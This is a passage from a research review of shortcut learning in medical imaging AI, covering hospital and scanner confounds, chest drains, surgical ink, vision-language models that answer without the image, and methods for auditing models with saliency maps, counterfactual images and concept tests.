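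The trivial model, which uses only the hospital system's pneumonia rate, reached 0.861 on the pooled images because most positives came from Mount Sinai and most negatives came from the NIH. The pooled test set had 22,062 NIH images with a pneumonia prevalence of 1.2%, and 8,388 Mount Sinai images with a prevalence of 34.2%. That is about 265 positive images from the NIH and 2,869 from Mount Sinai, so Mount Sinai contributed about 92% of the positives. The NIH contributed about 80% of the negatives (21,797 of 27,316).

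In 73% of random pairs of one positive and one negative image, the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from the NIH, so sorting by hospital puts them in the right order. In 25%, both come from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts as half. In the remaining 2%, the order is wrong. The AUC is therefore 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86.

Much of the fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 probably reflects this inflated starting point. Pooling the data made the internal estimate misleading but did not visibly harm the model. In Indiana, the jointly trained network did no worse than the two networks each trained on a single hospital system, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756.

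None of this proves that the network used a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, to test it. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on pooled internal test | AUC in Indiana |
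|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the internal and external AUCs were almost the same. Internal AUC rose as the rates moved apart, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so easier cases at one hospital can't explain the rise. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The decline in AUC on the Indiana images is less certain, because only 39 of them showed pneumonia. The interval for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps with that for the most unequal one (0.552 to 0.730).

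Training and testing a network at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed the images afterwards.

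### Text markers, chest drains and surgical ink

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. Every difference between the sources therefore also distinguished images with COVID-19 from those without it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way, using 408 COVID-19 images collected mostly from scientific publications and the NIH's 112,120 images without COVID-19. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other sources.

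DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset because both its COVID-19 images and its other images came from the Valencia region of Spain. But networks trained on it also did well on test images from the same dataset and badly on images from elsewhere. The same gap appeared with simpler networks, and when networks were scored only on COVID-19 cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The second result makes it unlikely that a different definition of the disease caused the gap.

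To check one suspected cue, they swapped the letters that mark left and right between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the first image's odds as much, and only four raised the second image's odds as much. The published example is a single pair of images, but it shows that the marker itself changed the output.

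These models probably harmed few patients. In an article from the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), DeGrave described their clinical use as "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Other shortcuts come from treatment. A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung, and doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a radiologist reviewing a network's errors on NIH images noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. A radiologist then checked each pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain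 and 0.77 for those without.

The overall AUC of 0.87 would have hidden the problem. (The three figures don't quite fit together. If the disease-free patients were the same in each comparison, the overall AUC should be about 0.91.) Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the patients a model could help are those without one, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

This comparison is between different patients, so part of the gap might have another cause. For example, the cases without drains may have been smaller and harder to see. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Winkler and colleagues, avoids this weakness by testing the same skin lesions with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas both ways and ran a network approved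 for the European market on both sets of images.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the network's false alarms but lowered its AUC by less than 0.05. Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings were more common on melanomas in the training images. The network raised fewer false alarms on the cropped images than on the uncropped images without ink, so something else around the lesions may also have misled it.

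### Shortcuts in newer models

Larger and more varied training sets have not removed the problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models for microscope images of tissue. The medical centre was easier to predict from the models' features than the type of cancer or the organ the tissue came from. A classifier built on these features made errors in cancer type that were traceable to images of other cancers from the same centre.

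Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, can pick up the older cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested one on separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays and found that "wiring" was among the concepts it relied on most. The images that matched this concept showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which indicate that a doctor already suspected illness. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. Its developers argue that a written explanation lets a reader catch such a mistake, but this works only if the explanation names the cue that produced the answer.

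These models can also answer mostly from the wording of the question and hardly use the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested several models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from Boston. One answered yes every time. Another changed its answers from image to image, but the changes didn't follow the correct labels. Four others used the image, but when the researchers replaced the X-ray with one that had the opposite label, these models repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were wrong for the new image. A medical language model that received only the question scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that also received the X-ray.

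*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that two of four small models missed the pneumothorax in all 432 X-rays that showed one. A model that always answers that a finding is absent is correct for every patient without it, so its accuracy over many questions can look acceptable. One of the two also gave a fluent anatomical justification for its wrong answer.

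### How to test for a shortcut

An easy first test is whether the images reveal where they came from. The tester trains a network to predict the hospital, department or scanner instead of the disease, then checks it on held-out patients. If it succeeds, the tester should compare how common the disease is at each source, because a recognisable scanner offers no shortcut by itself if the disease is equally common on every scanner. A hospital can run the test on its own images, but it needs the supplier to provide the disease rate by site and scanner in the training data.

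The 2023 study *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used a related method, with networks designed to respond only to one property of an image, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate COVID-19 images from the others, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

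Masking tests whether the label is predictable without the diseased part of the image. For a pneumonia model, the tester covers both lungs with a rectangle of fixed size and scores the images again. (A mask that follows the outline of each lung can reveal disease through its shape.) If AUC stays well above 0.5, the model is using something outside the lungs. If it falls to 0.5, the result is harder to interpret, because the model was never trained on images with rectangles and may fail for that reason. Training a new network on masked images avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the existing model uses the rest of the image, only whether the rest of the image can predict the label in that dataset. For a vision-language model, the equivalent test is to ask the same questions without the image.

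The reverse procedure, showing the model only the diseased region, worked well for surgical ink but won't remove every cue. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping an X-ray to the lungs would therefore remove the metal marker but leave plenty of other information that identifies the hospital.

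To test whether the model relies on a suspected cue, the tester compares its scores on cases with and without the cue. It is best to edit the cue in the same image or photograph the same patient with and without it. Each case then serves as its own control, so the test needs far fewer patients than a comparison between groups. Editing an image can also change the score for reasons unrelated to the cue, so the tester should make random edits of the same size for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did. If editing isn't possible, the tester can divide the diseased patients by whether they have the cue and compare the model's sensitivity in the two groups at the threshold the hospital will use.

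The tester first has to suspect a particular cue. A clinician can look through the missed cases and false alarms for a common feature, which is how the chest-drain problem was found. Software can also sort cases into clusters according to the network's internal features. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for the pneumothorax images, 84% of cases in the cluster with few errors had a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster with many. The same method did not separate the relevant groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. Counterfactual images, which are computer-altered versions of a patient's image, can also reveal cues that nobody suspected.

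A model gains no advantage from recognising the hospital or scanner if the disease is equally common at each one. The tester can draw a test set balanced in this way and compare the AUC with the original figure. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital or scanner does much the same without discarding any patients. If the supplier can also retrain the model on balanced data, the tester can see whether it does better without the shortcut, though balancing may mean leaving out most of the positive cases from one site.

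### Estimating the loss without outside data

A developer with data from only one place can't measure performance elsewhere. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose estimating it by scrambling the data. They randomly rearrange the pixels of each image, which destroys all anatomy but preserves the overall mix of light and dark. They then train a new model on the scrambled images. If its AUC is above 0.5, something other than anatomy predicts the label, and they subtract the excess:

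estimated external AUC = internal AUC − (AUC on scrambled data − 0.5)

They tried this on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, including X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries. These are four of their 11 comparisons:

| Training data and outside test data | Internal AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Measured external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston to California | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
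| Chest X-rays, California to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public collection to Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Heart tracings, PTB-XL to LUDB | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the internal AUC overstated the external AUC by 0.20, while the corrected estimate understated it by 0.04. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the 0.04 figure. Regardless of direction, the corrected estimate was off by about 0.05, and by 0.18 for the heart tracings. It was closer than the internal AUC in eight of the 11 comparisons, but the internal AUC was closer for the Californian X-rays.

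The subtraction is a rule of thumb, since shortcuts and real signs of disease don't have to contribute separately to an AUC. Scrambled images may also contain real evidence, for instance if diseased lungs make the whole X-ray paler. Ong Ly and colleagues checked this by testing the models trained on scrambled images on scrambled images from other hospitals. The average AUC was 0.52, so very little of what those models had learned worked elsewhere. The method seems most useful for flagging suspect results. An AUC of 0.80 for detecting COVID-19 in images without recognisable anatomy is reason enough to distrust the AUC of 0.99.

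### What a pass leaves open

A model that passes an external test may still rely on a shortcut that also works at the outside hospital. Doctors everywhere treat a pneumothorax with drains, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same drain pattern in images from California and the NIH. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at outside hospitals. Some of the performance the networks retained in their external test may therefore have come from shortcuts.

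Adding or removing a cue tests only that cue. A model that ignores ink may still respond to rulers, hair or the camera. Some cues are invisible to people, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out, so a clinician reviewing the errors won't find them. Scrambling an image misses any shortcut that depends on shape or position, and it leaves the mix of light and dark unchanged. Masking the lungs misses cues inside them, including most of a chest drain. Balancing only by hospital misses differences between departments.

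A bad result also needs careful interpretation, because a model may encode the hospital without relying on it, as it may with age, sex and race. The clearest evidence that a model relies on a cue is that its output changes when only the cue changes.

### Training methods meant to prevent shortcuts

The most dependable remedy is to collect images of sick and healthy patients at the same places, on the same machines and in the same period. AutoQC, a free program described in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, can help find problems beforehand by summarising large collections and selecting images for manual review. Adding another hospital's data may not help. When Ong Ly and colleagues added NIH images to the Boston training set, AUC on the Californian images was 0.69, down from 0.73 with Boston images alone.

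Other methods change the training. One gives extra weight to the group with the worst results. This narrowed the gap between age groups in the study by Yang and colleagues, and could also help pneumothorax patients without a drain. As *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes, someone must know the groups or be able to approximate them. Another method, used in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), trains the network to imitate a second network that is free of the shortcut, but someone has to produce that second network. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) separates the features that indicate disease from those that indicate several known shortcuts, and reports success on two MRI collections and one X-ray collection.

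Methods that make a network ignore the source of its data don't work when every sick patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another. Removing everything that distinguishes the sources would also remove everything that distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. Janizek makes this point in the Allen School article about the COVID-19 collections.

Adding noise to training images can reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut even when no one has identified the shortcut. Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, randomly added four kinds of speckle and grain to training X-rays to make a network rely less on the fine texture left by a particular scanner. They trained it to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia using 509 images from the Valencia region, cropped to the lungs. On 849 images from the United States and Germany, average AUC rose from 0.827 to 0.879. Internal AUC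 fell from 0.886 to 0.858, a loss that would be worth accepting if the gain on outside images is real.

The gain on external images is hard to interpret because each source supplied only one of the two diseases, in both training and the external test. A network could therefore still score better by responding to differences between sources. Noise also helped much less when the training images came from unrelated hospitals. With COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from the NIH, adding noise raised external AUC only from 0.747 to 0.774. At the threshold used, the network classified about 88% of the external COVID-19 cases as ordinary pneumonia, with or without noise.

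### When context is legitimate evidence

Removing a cue does not always improve a model. Doctors also use context, and they find an X-ray easier to interpret when they know the patient's age and symptoms. DeGrave gives the example of a model that recognises an elderly patient and infers a higher risk of COVID-19, an association he calls unexpected and hard to see, but "not wrong per se". Ong Ly and colleagues mention obesity, which is a risk factor for an enlarged heart and may also be detectable from the overall brightness of an X-ray.

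A reasonable way to judge a cue is to ask whether it will be present when the model runs and whether it will have the same relationship to the disease at the hospital that uses the model. Age usually meets both conditions. A chest drain fails the first because it appears only after someone has made the diagnosis. The image texture produced by a scanner fails the second because another hospital may use that scanner for its healthiest patients.

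Even legitimate context can mislead clinicians who don't know the model has used it. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia were about 1.4 times as high on the wards as in the emergency department. Suppose a model's predicted risk of 50% already reflects this difference. A doctor who then raises the estimate because the patient is on a ward counts the same fact twice and arrives at 59%. Developers can make this double counting less likely by entering age or location as a separate, visible input and training the network to ignore traces of it in the image.

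The review of foundation models cites an experiment in which Zhang (2026) removed hospital information from the features of UNI, a pathology foundation model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, and the AUC for detecting disease fell from 0.982 to 0.961. The 0.021 lost in disease detection may have come from a shortcut, from real differences between the hospitals' patients, or from both. Testing both versions on patients from a hospital whose data went into neither would show which one diagnoses new patients better.

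## Inspecting what a trained network has learned

The most reliable tests for shortcuts start from a suspected cue, such as a chest drain or surgical ink. Without a suspected cue, an auditor can use methods meant to reveal what the network responds to. Most of these are post-hoc explanation methods, which are separate from the network and applied after training. Each gives only a partial account of the learned rule, and that account may be wrong, so the auditor has to test the explanation as well as the model.

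| Method | Question it addresses | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Which regions of this image raised the score? | The network's internal values and gradients |
| LIME and SHAP | How much did each region add to the score? | Scores for many altered versions of the image |
| Counterfactual images | What change to this image would change the output? | An image generator and, usually, the network's gradients |
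| Concept tests and sparse autoencoders | Which clinical features does the network contain or respond to? | Usually the network's internal values |
| Written rationales | What reasons accompany the answer? | The text and, for the strictest test, a way to edit it before the model answers |

A hospital that has bought a commercial product can often see only its output, so it cannot use several of these methods unless the supplier cooperates.

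### Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP

A saliency map is a heatmap that estimates how much each region of an image contributed to the prediction. Grad-CAM draws one from the last layers of an image network. These layers represent the image as a coarse grid, with one number at each position for every pattern, or channel, that the network has learned to detect. In one network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, a 320 by 320 pixel X-ray becomes a 10 by 10 grid with 1,024 channels.

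Let A_k(u, v) be the value of channel k at position (u, v) on a grid of H by W positions, and let z be the network's score for a disease before it becomes a probability. Grad-CAM first calculates how much each channel affects the score, by averaging the gradient over all positions:

α_k = (1/HW) × Σ ∂z/∂A_k(u, v)

It then adds up the channels at each position, weighted by these effects, and keeps only the positive totals:

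map(u, v) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(u, v))

Many networks compute a score by averaging each channel of a grid, multiplying the averages by fixed weights and adding the results. As Chapagai and colleagues point out, a Grad-CAM heatmap for such a network rearranges evidence that the score already summarises, so it isn't an independent check on the score. Suppose a grid has four positions and two channels, with values 3, 1, 0, 0 in the first channel and 0, 0, 2, 0 in the second. With weights of 2 and −1 and no constant term, the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Applying the same weights at each position gives 6, 2, −2 and 0, and their average is also 1.5. Grad-CAM divides these four values by four and replaces the negative one with zero, so the heatmap is brightest at the first position.

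LIME and SHAP work by hiding parts of the image and recording what happens to the output. Suppose a pneumonia model responds to two regions of an X-ray, a cloudy patch of lung and a metal marker:

| Lung patch | Marker | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.30 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.60 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.10 |

SHAP averages the effect of revealing a region over every order in which the regions could be revealed. Revealing the lung patch adds 0.20 to the predicted probability if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after the marker, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The marker adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the probabilities with everything visible and everything hidden.

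LIME fits a simple additive formula to the same altered images and gives more weight to those closest to the original. If each hidden region halves an image's weight, LIME assigns 0.27 to the lung patch and 0.57 to the marker. These values don't have to add up to 0.80.

A real X-ray has too many regions to try every combination, so both methods use samples. Chapagai and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered versions of each X-ray and estimated SHAP values from 100 samples. The credits also depend on what replaces a hidden region. The researchers blacked it out for LIME and used other patients' X-rays as the background for SHAP. As with masking the lungs, the blacked-out patch itself may cause part of the change in the output.

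In the example, either method would expose the marker as a shortcut, because the marker occupies its own area of the image. A heatmap is less useful when several possible cues occupy the same area. If it highlights a mole, the network may be responding to the mole's colour, its border or the lighting.

### Early tests of saliency maps

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for saliency maps. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the new map looks about the same, it can't depend much on what the network has learned. In their tests, some saliency methods produced maps that barely changed. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the trained weights and still misrepresent how the network uses the image.

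In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists, using Stanford X-rays on which radiologists had outlined each finding. The maps located the findings less accurately than radiologists did. A common measure of this accuracy is the hit rate, the share of findings for which the map's brightest point falls inside the outline. The hit rate can't distinguish between two possible reasons for a miss: the map may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network is using something other than the disease.

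### Whether a map reveals errors at a new hospital

Suppliers often present heatmaps as a safeguard, assuming that a clinician will notice when the bright area is in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps contain the information needed for this to work. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the NIH chest X-rays. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. They tested both networks on 21,834 X-rays from NIH patients kept out of training, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

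Both networks still ranked patients fairly well at the new hospitals. DenseNet-121's average AUC over eight shared findings was 0.857 at the NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. Over the ten findings shared with Hanoi, its average was 0.829 at the NIH and 0.893 in Hanoi. The Hanoi figure may be higher because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports.

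The thresholds set on NIH data transferred badly. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for oedema, fluid in the lung tissue, fell from 42.4% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, where it detected one of 121 cases. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. AUC for both findings was still above 0.82 at Stanford, so a hospital that checked only AUC would have missed these drops. ViT-B/16 detected none of the Stanford oedema cases. Sensitivity rose for some other findings, so the mix of errors differed between the hospitals.

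Between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags were wrong, depending on the network and site, so there were many errors a heatmap could reveal. But the maps often missed the finding. On 520 findings that radiologists had also marked at Stanford, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. DenseNet-121's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts, which are large targets, at the NIH, but only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. Both networks' maps had passed the randomisation check.

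A hospital has no radiologist's outline for each new patient, so Chapagai and colleagues also needed a measure that works without one. They used what they call anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the map's weight on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest fills)

If the chest fills half the image and receives 80% of the weight, enrichment is 1.6; if the weight is spread evenly, it is 1. They then calculated an AUC for detecting errors, which is the probability that a random correct flag scores above a random wrong one. For comparison, they calculated the same AUC using the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold.

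| AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121, map alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121, change from adding the map to a detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, map alone | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| ViT-B/16, change from adding the map to a detector | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

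The detector in the table combined confidence with how closely the network's outputs agreed for an X-ray and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the detector on NIH patients, as a supplier would before delivery. Adding the map improved the AUC by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 at any site.

Adding the Grad-CAM map to DenseNet-121's detector made it worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the fitted detector used concentration as evidence of an error. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right. The relationship also reversed with LIME and SHAP, so Grad-CAM wasn't the cause. Most of the reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital and how often it was wrong about each. Within a single finding, the map was close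 to useless at both hospitals, with median AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53.

Refitting the detector on local labels gave the map a positive weight in Hanoi, but did not clearly improve the detection of wrong flags at any site. It did help detect missed findings, raising the AUC by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks at Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital with enough labelled cases to do this would do better to use them to reset its thresholds. Confidence was a useful but only moderate guide to errors. Keeping the more confident half of DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi lowered the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%.

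Enrichment is a crude summary of a heatmap because it measures only whether the weight falls on the chest, and almost everything that could be mistaken for a chest disease is also on the chest. A radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong lung, which enrichment would miss. No radiologists read the maps in the study, so it can't rule out that the maps could help them in this way. It does show that a map centred on the chest is no reason to trust a flag.

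### Heatmaps from vision-language models

Vision-language models can produce heatmaps from their attention weights, which determine how much each patch of the image contributes at a given step of the calculation. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared these heatmaps with a direct test, which divided each X-ray into 256 patches, greyed out one at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. If the heatmap were right, greying out its brightest patches would change that preference the most.

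For three versions of MedGemma-4B, a Google model, the rank correlation between a patch's brightness on the heatmap and its effect on the answer was between −0.05 and −0.17 on Spanish X-rays and about +0.06 on Vietnamese ones. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the heatmaps gave almost no information about which patches affected the answer. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Hiding one patch at a time can underestimate the importance of a finding that covers several patches, but this is unlikely to explain such weak correlations in every model.

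Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the same protocol, but the published figures make the contrast with the vision-language models less clear. One classifier's Grad-CAM maps had a hit rate of 37.5% and placed 21% of their weight inside the radiologists' outlines. The best MedGemma maps had a hit rate of 51% and also placed about 21% inside. The published patch-by-patch correlations cover only the vision-language models. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tests a wider range of methods and reports that they, too, often failed to identify the evidence behind an answer. It proposes altering named anatomical regions and measuring the effect of each change.

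### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a patient's image altered just enough to change the model's output. Comparing it with the original can reveal cues that a heatmap can't separate, such as a mole's colour and its border. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, audits five skin-lesion classifiers this way and is the most thorough medical example. It appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). DeGrave also led the earlier COVID-19 study in which swapping the side markers on two X-rays changed a network's output.

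The five classifiers were two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic models (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and a reconstruction of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition. Developers of some other products declined to share their models. DeGrave and colleagues used 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying skin instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. All showed melanomas or harmless lesions that resemble them.

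For each classifier and each type of image, the researchers trained a generator to alter images so that the classifier's output changed. The generator produced two versions of every image, one meant to be classified as benign and the other as malignant. Both versions should contain the generator's general distortions, so comparing them with each other avoids mistaking those distortions for the classifier's cues. The researchers discarded pairs that didn't change the classifier's decision or had visible defects.

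Two dermatologists, blinded and working independently, then examined the remaining pairs in random order. They judged which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Across thousands of images, the researchers counted how often each difference appeared and checked whether it was more common in the malignant version.

| Feature | Typical effect on the classifiers | Medical meaning |
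|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists also consider it suspicious |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards melanoma for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | A recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | A recognised sign |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes the reverse in photographs | May indicate the part of the body |
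| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | May indicate age or sun exposure, but in no diagnostic guideline |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in photographs | Skin tone, shadow or camera settings |
| Pinker image | Differs between classifiers | Lighting or colour balance |

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, so all five relied partly on a feature that dermatologists use. Classifiers almost certainly should not rely on lighting or colour balance, because a different lamp could then change the diagnosis. Hair and brown spots are harder to judge because they may carry real information about the patient.

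DeGrave and colleagues tested one of these cues without a generator by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score, by up to 0.17 on average, and raised Scanoma's, consistent with the counterfactual images. This is the strongest evidence in the audit because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. They had no reliable way to make such controlled changes to most other features, such as the pigment network.

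Agreement with dermatologists was a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed most with the two dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. All five classifiers did poorly on the only collection known to have no overlap with their training data.

### Limits set by the image generator

A generator changes features together when they tend to occur together in its training images. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether darker surrounding skin in a malignant version stood for skin tone or poor lighting, which would call for different remedies. How often dermatologists note a feature doesn't measure its effect, because that also depends on how common the feature is and how easy it is to notice. The method would miss unusual features that the generator rarely produces.

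*TACE* (2024) notes that existing generation methods tend to change the shape of the whole organ as well as the diseased area. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), it can be hard to tell whether a change comes from the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's tendency to produce typical images or the search procedure. That paper proposes a method without a generator and argues that the most useful image for an audit is one close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if other images are more realistic.

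Counterfactual images are often judged by how realistic they look. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes retinal counterfactuals that experts found realistic, which shows that the generator draws convincing retinas but not that the classifier uses the features it drew. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* applies a stricter test by running three independent classifiers on altered tissue images. Their outputs moved in the intended direction, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one classifier, but the three would also agree if they had all learned the same shortcut.

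*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a Google workflow that treats the features found in counterfactual images as hypotheses. A panel from several disciplines then considers whether each feature has a biological cause or reflects something else, such as who gets access to care.

### Concept tests with known answers

A concept test measures whether the network responds to a feature that clinicians already name, such as the blue-white veil over some melanomas. The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. The tester collects images with and without the feature, records the network's internal values for each image and finds the direction that separates the two sets. The TCAV score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output. If the veil usually occurs with dark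 pigment, the direction may represent either.

Tests of such methods have usually had no known correct answer to check the results against. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) created one by training networks to detect a single feature, such as irregular pigment. A method that works should identify that feature when applied to such a network. They compared TCAV with their own counterfactual audit, which uses an image generator with seven controls, one for each feature on a standard melanoma checklist. Turning up one control while leaving the others unchanged shows how the network's output responds to that feature.

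The first attempt failed because of the network's training data. The network was meant to detect the blue-white veil, but it responded mainly to the controls for blood vessels and pigmentation. The veil was so rare that the "high veil" and "low veil" training images differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil, so the audit may have correctly identified what the network had learned. TCAV passed this test only because its example images had the same flaw.

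Rahman and colleagues then matched the training images so that they differed almost only in the target feature. The counterfactual audit identified the target in all 16 of the new networks, and TCAV in 11. The 16 networks cover only four features, four networks each, so they are not 16 independent successes. For three of the features, the audit also passed with labels from a second model. The fourth, regression (areas where a lesion has faded), had too few images for that test. TCAV did worse partly because, in the layers tested in two of the network types, a small step has the same effect on every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

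They also trained 18 networks on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so the networks could not learn anything about melanoma from them. Eleven of the 18 still responded most strongly to the pigmentation control, and 13% of their responses were positive and significant under the usual significance test. Anyone who audited only one of these networks could have wrongly concluded that it had learned a rule for melanoma.

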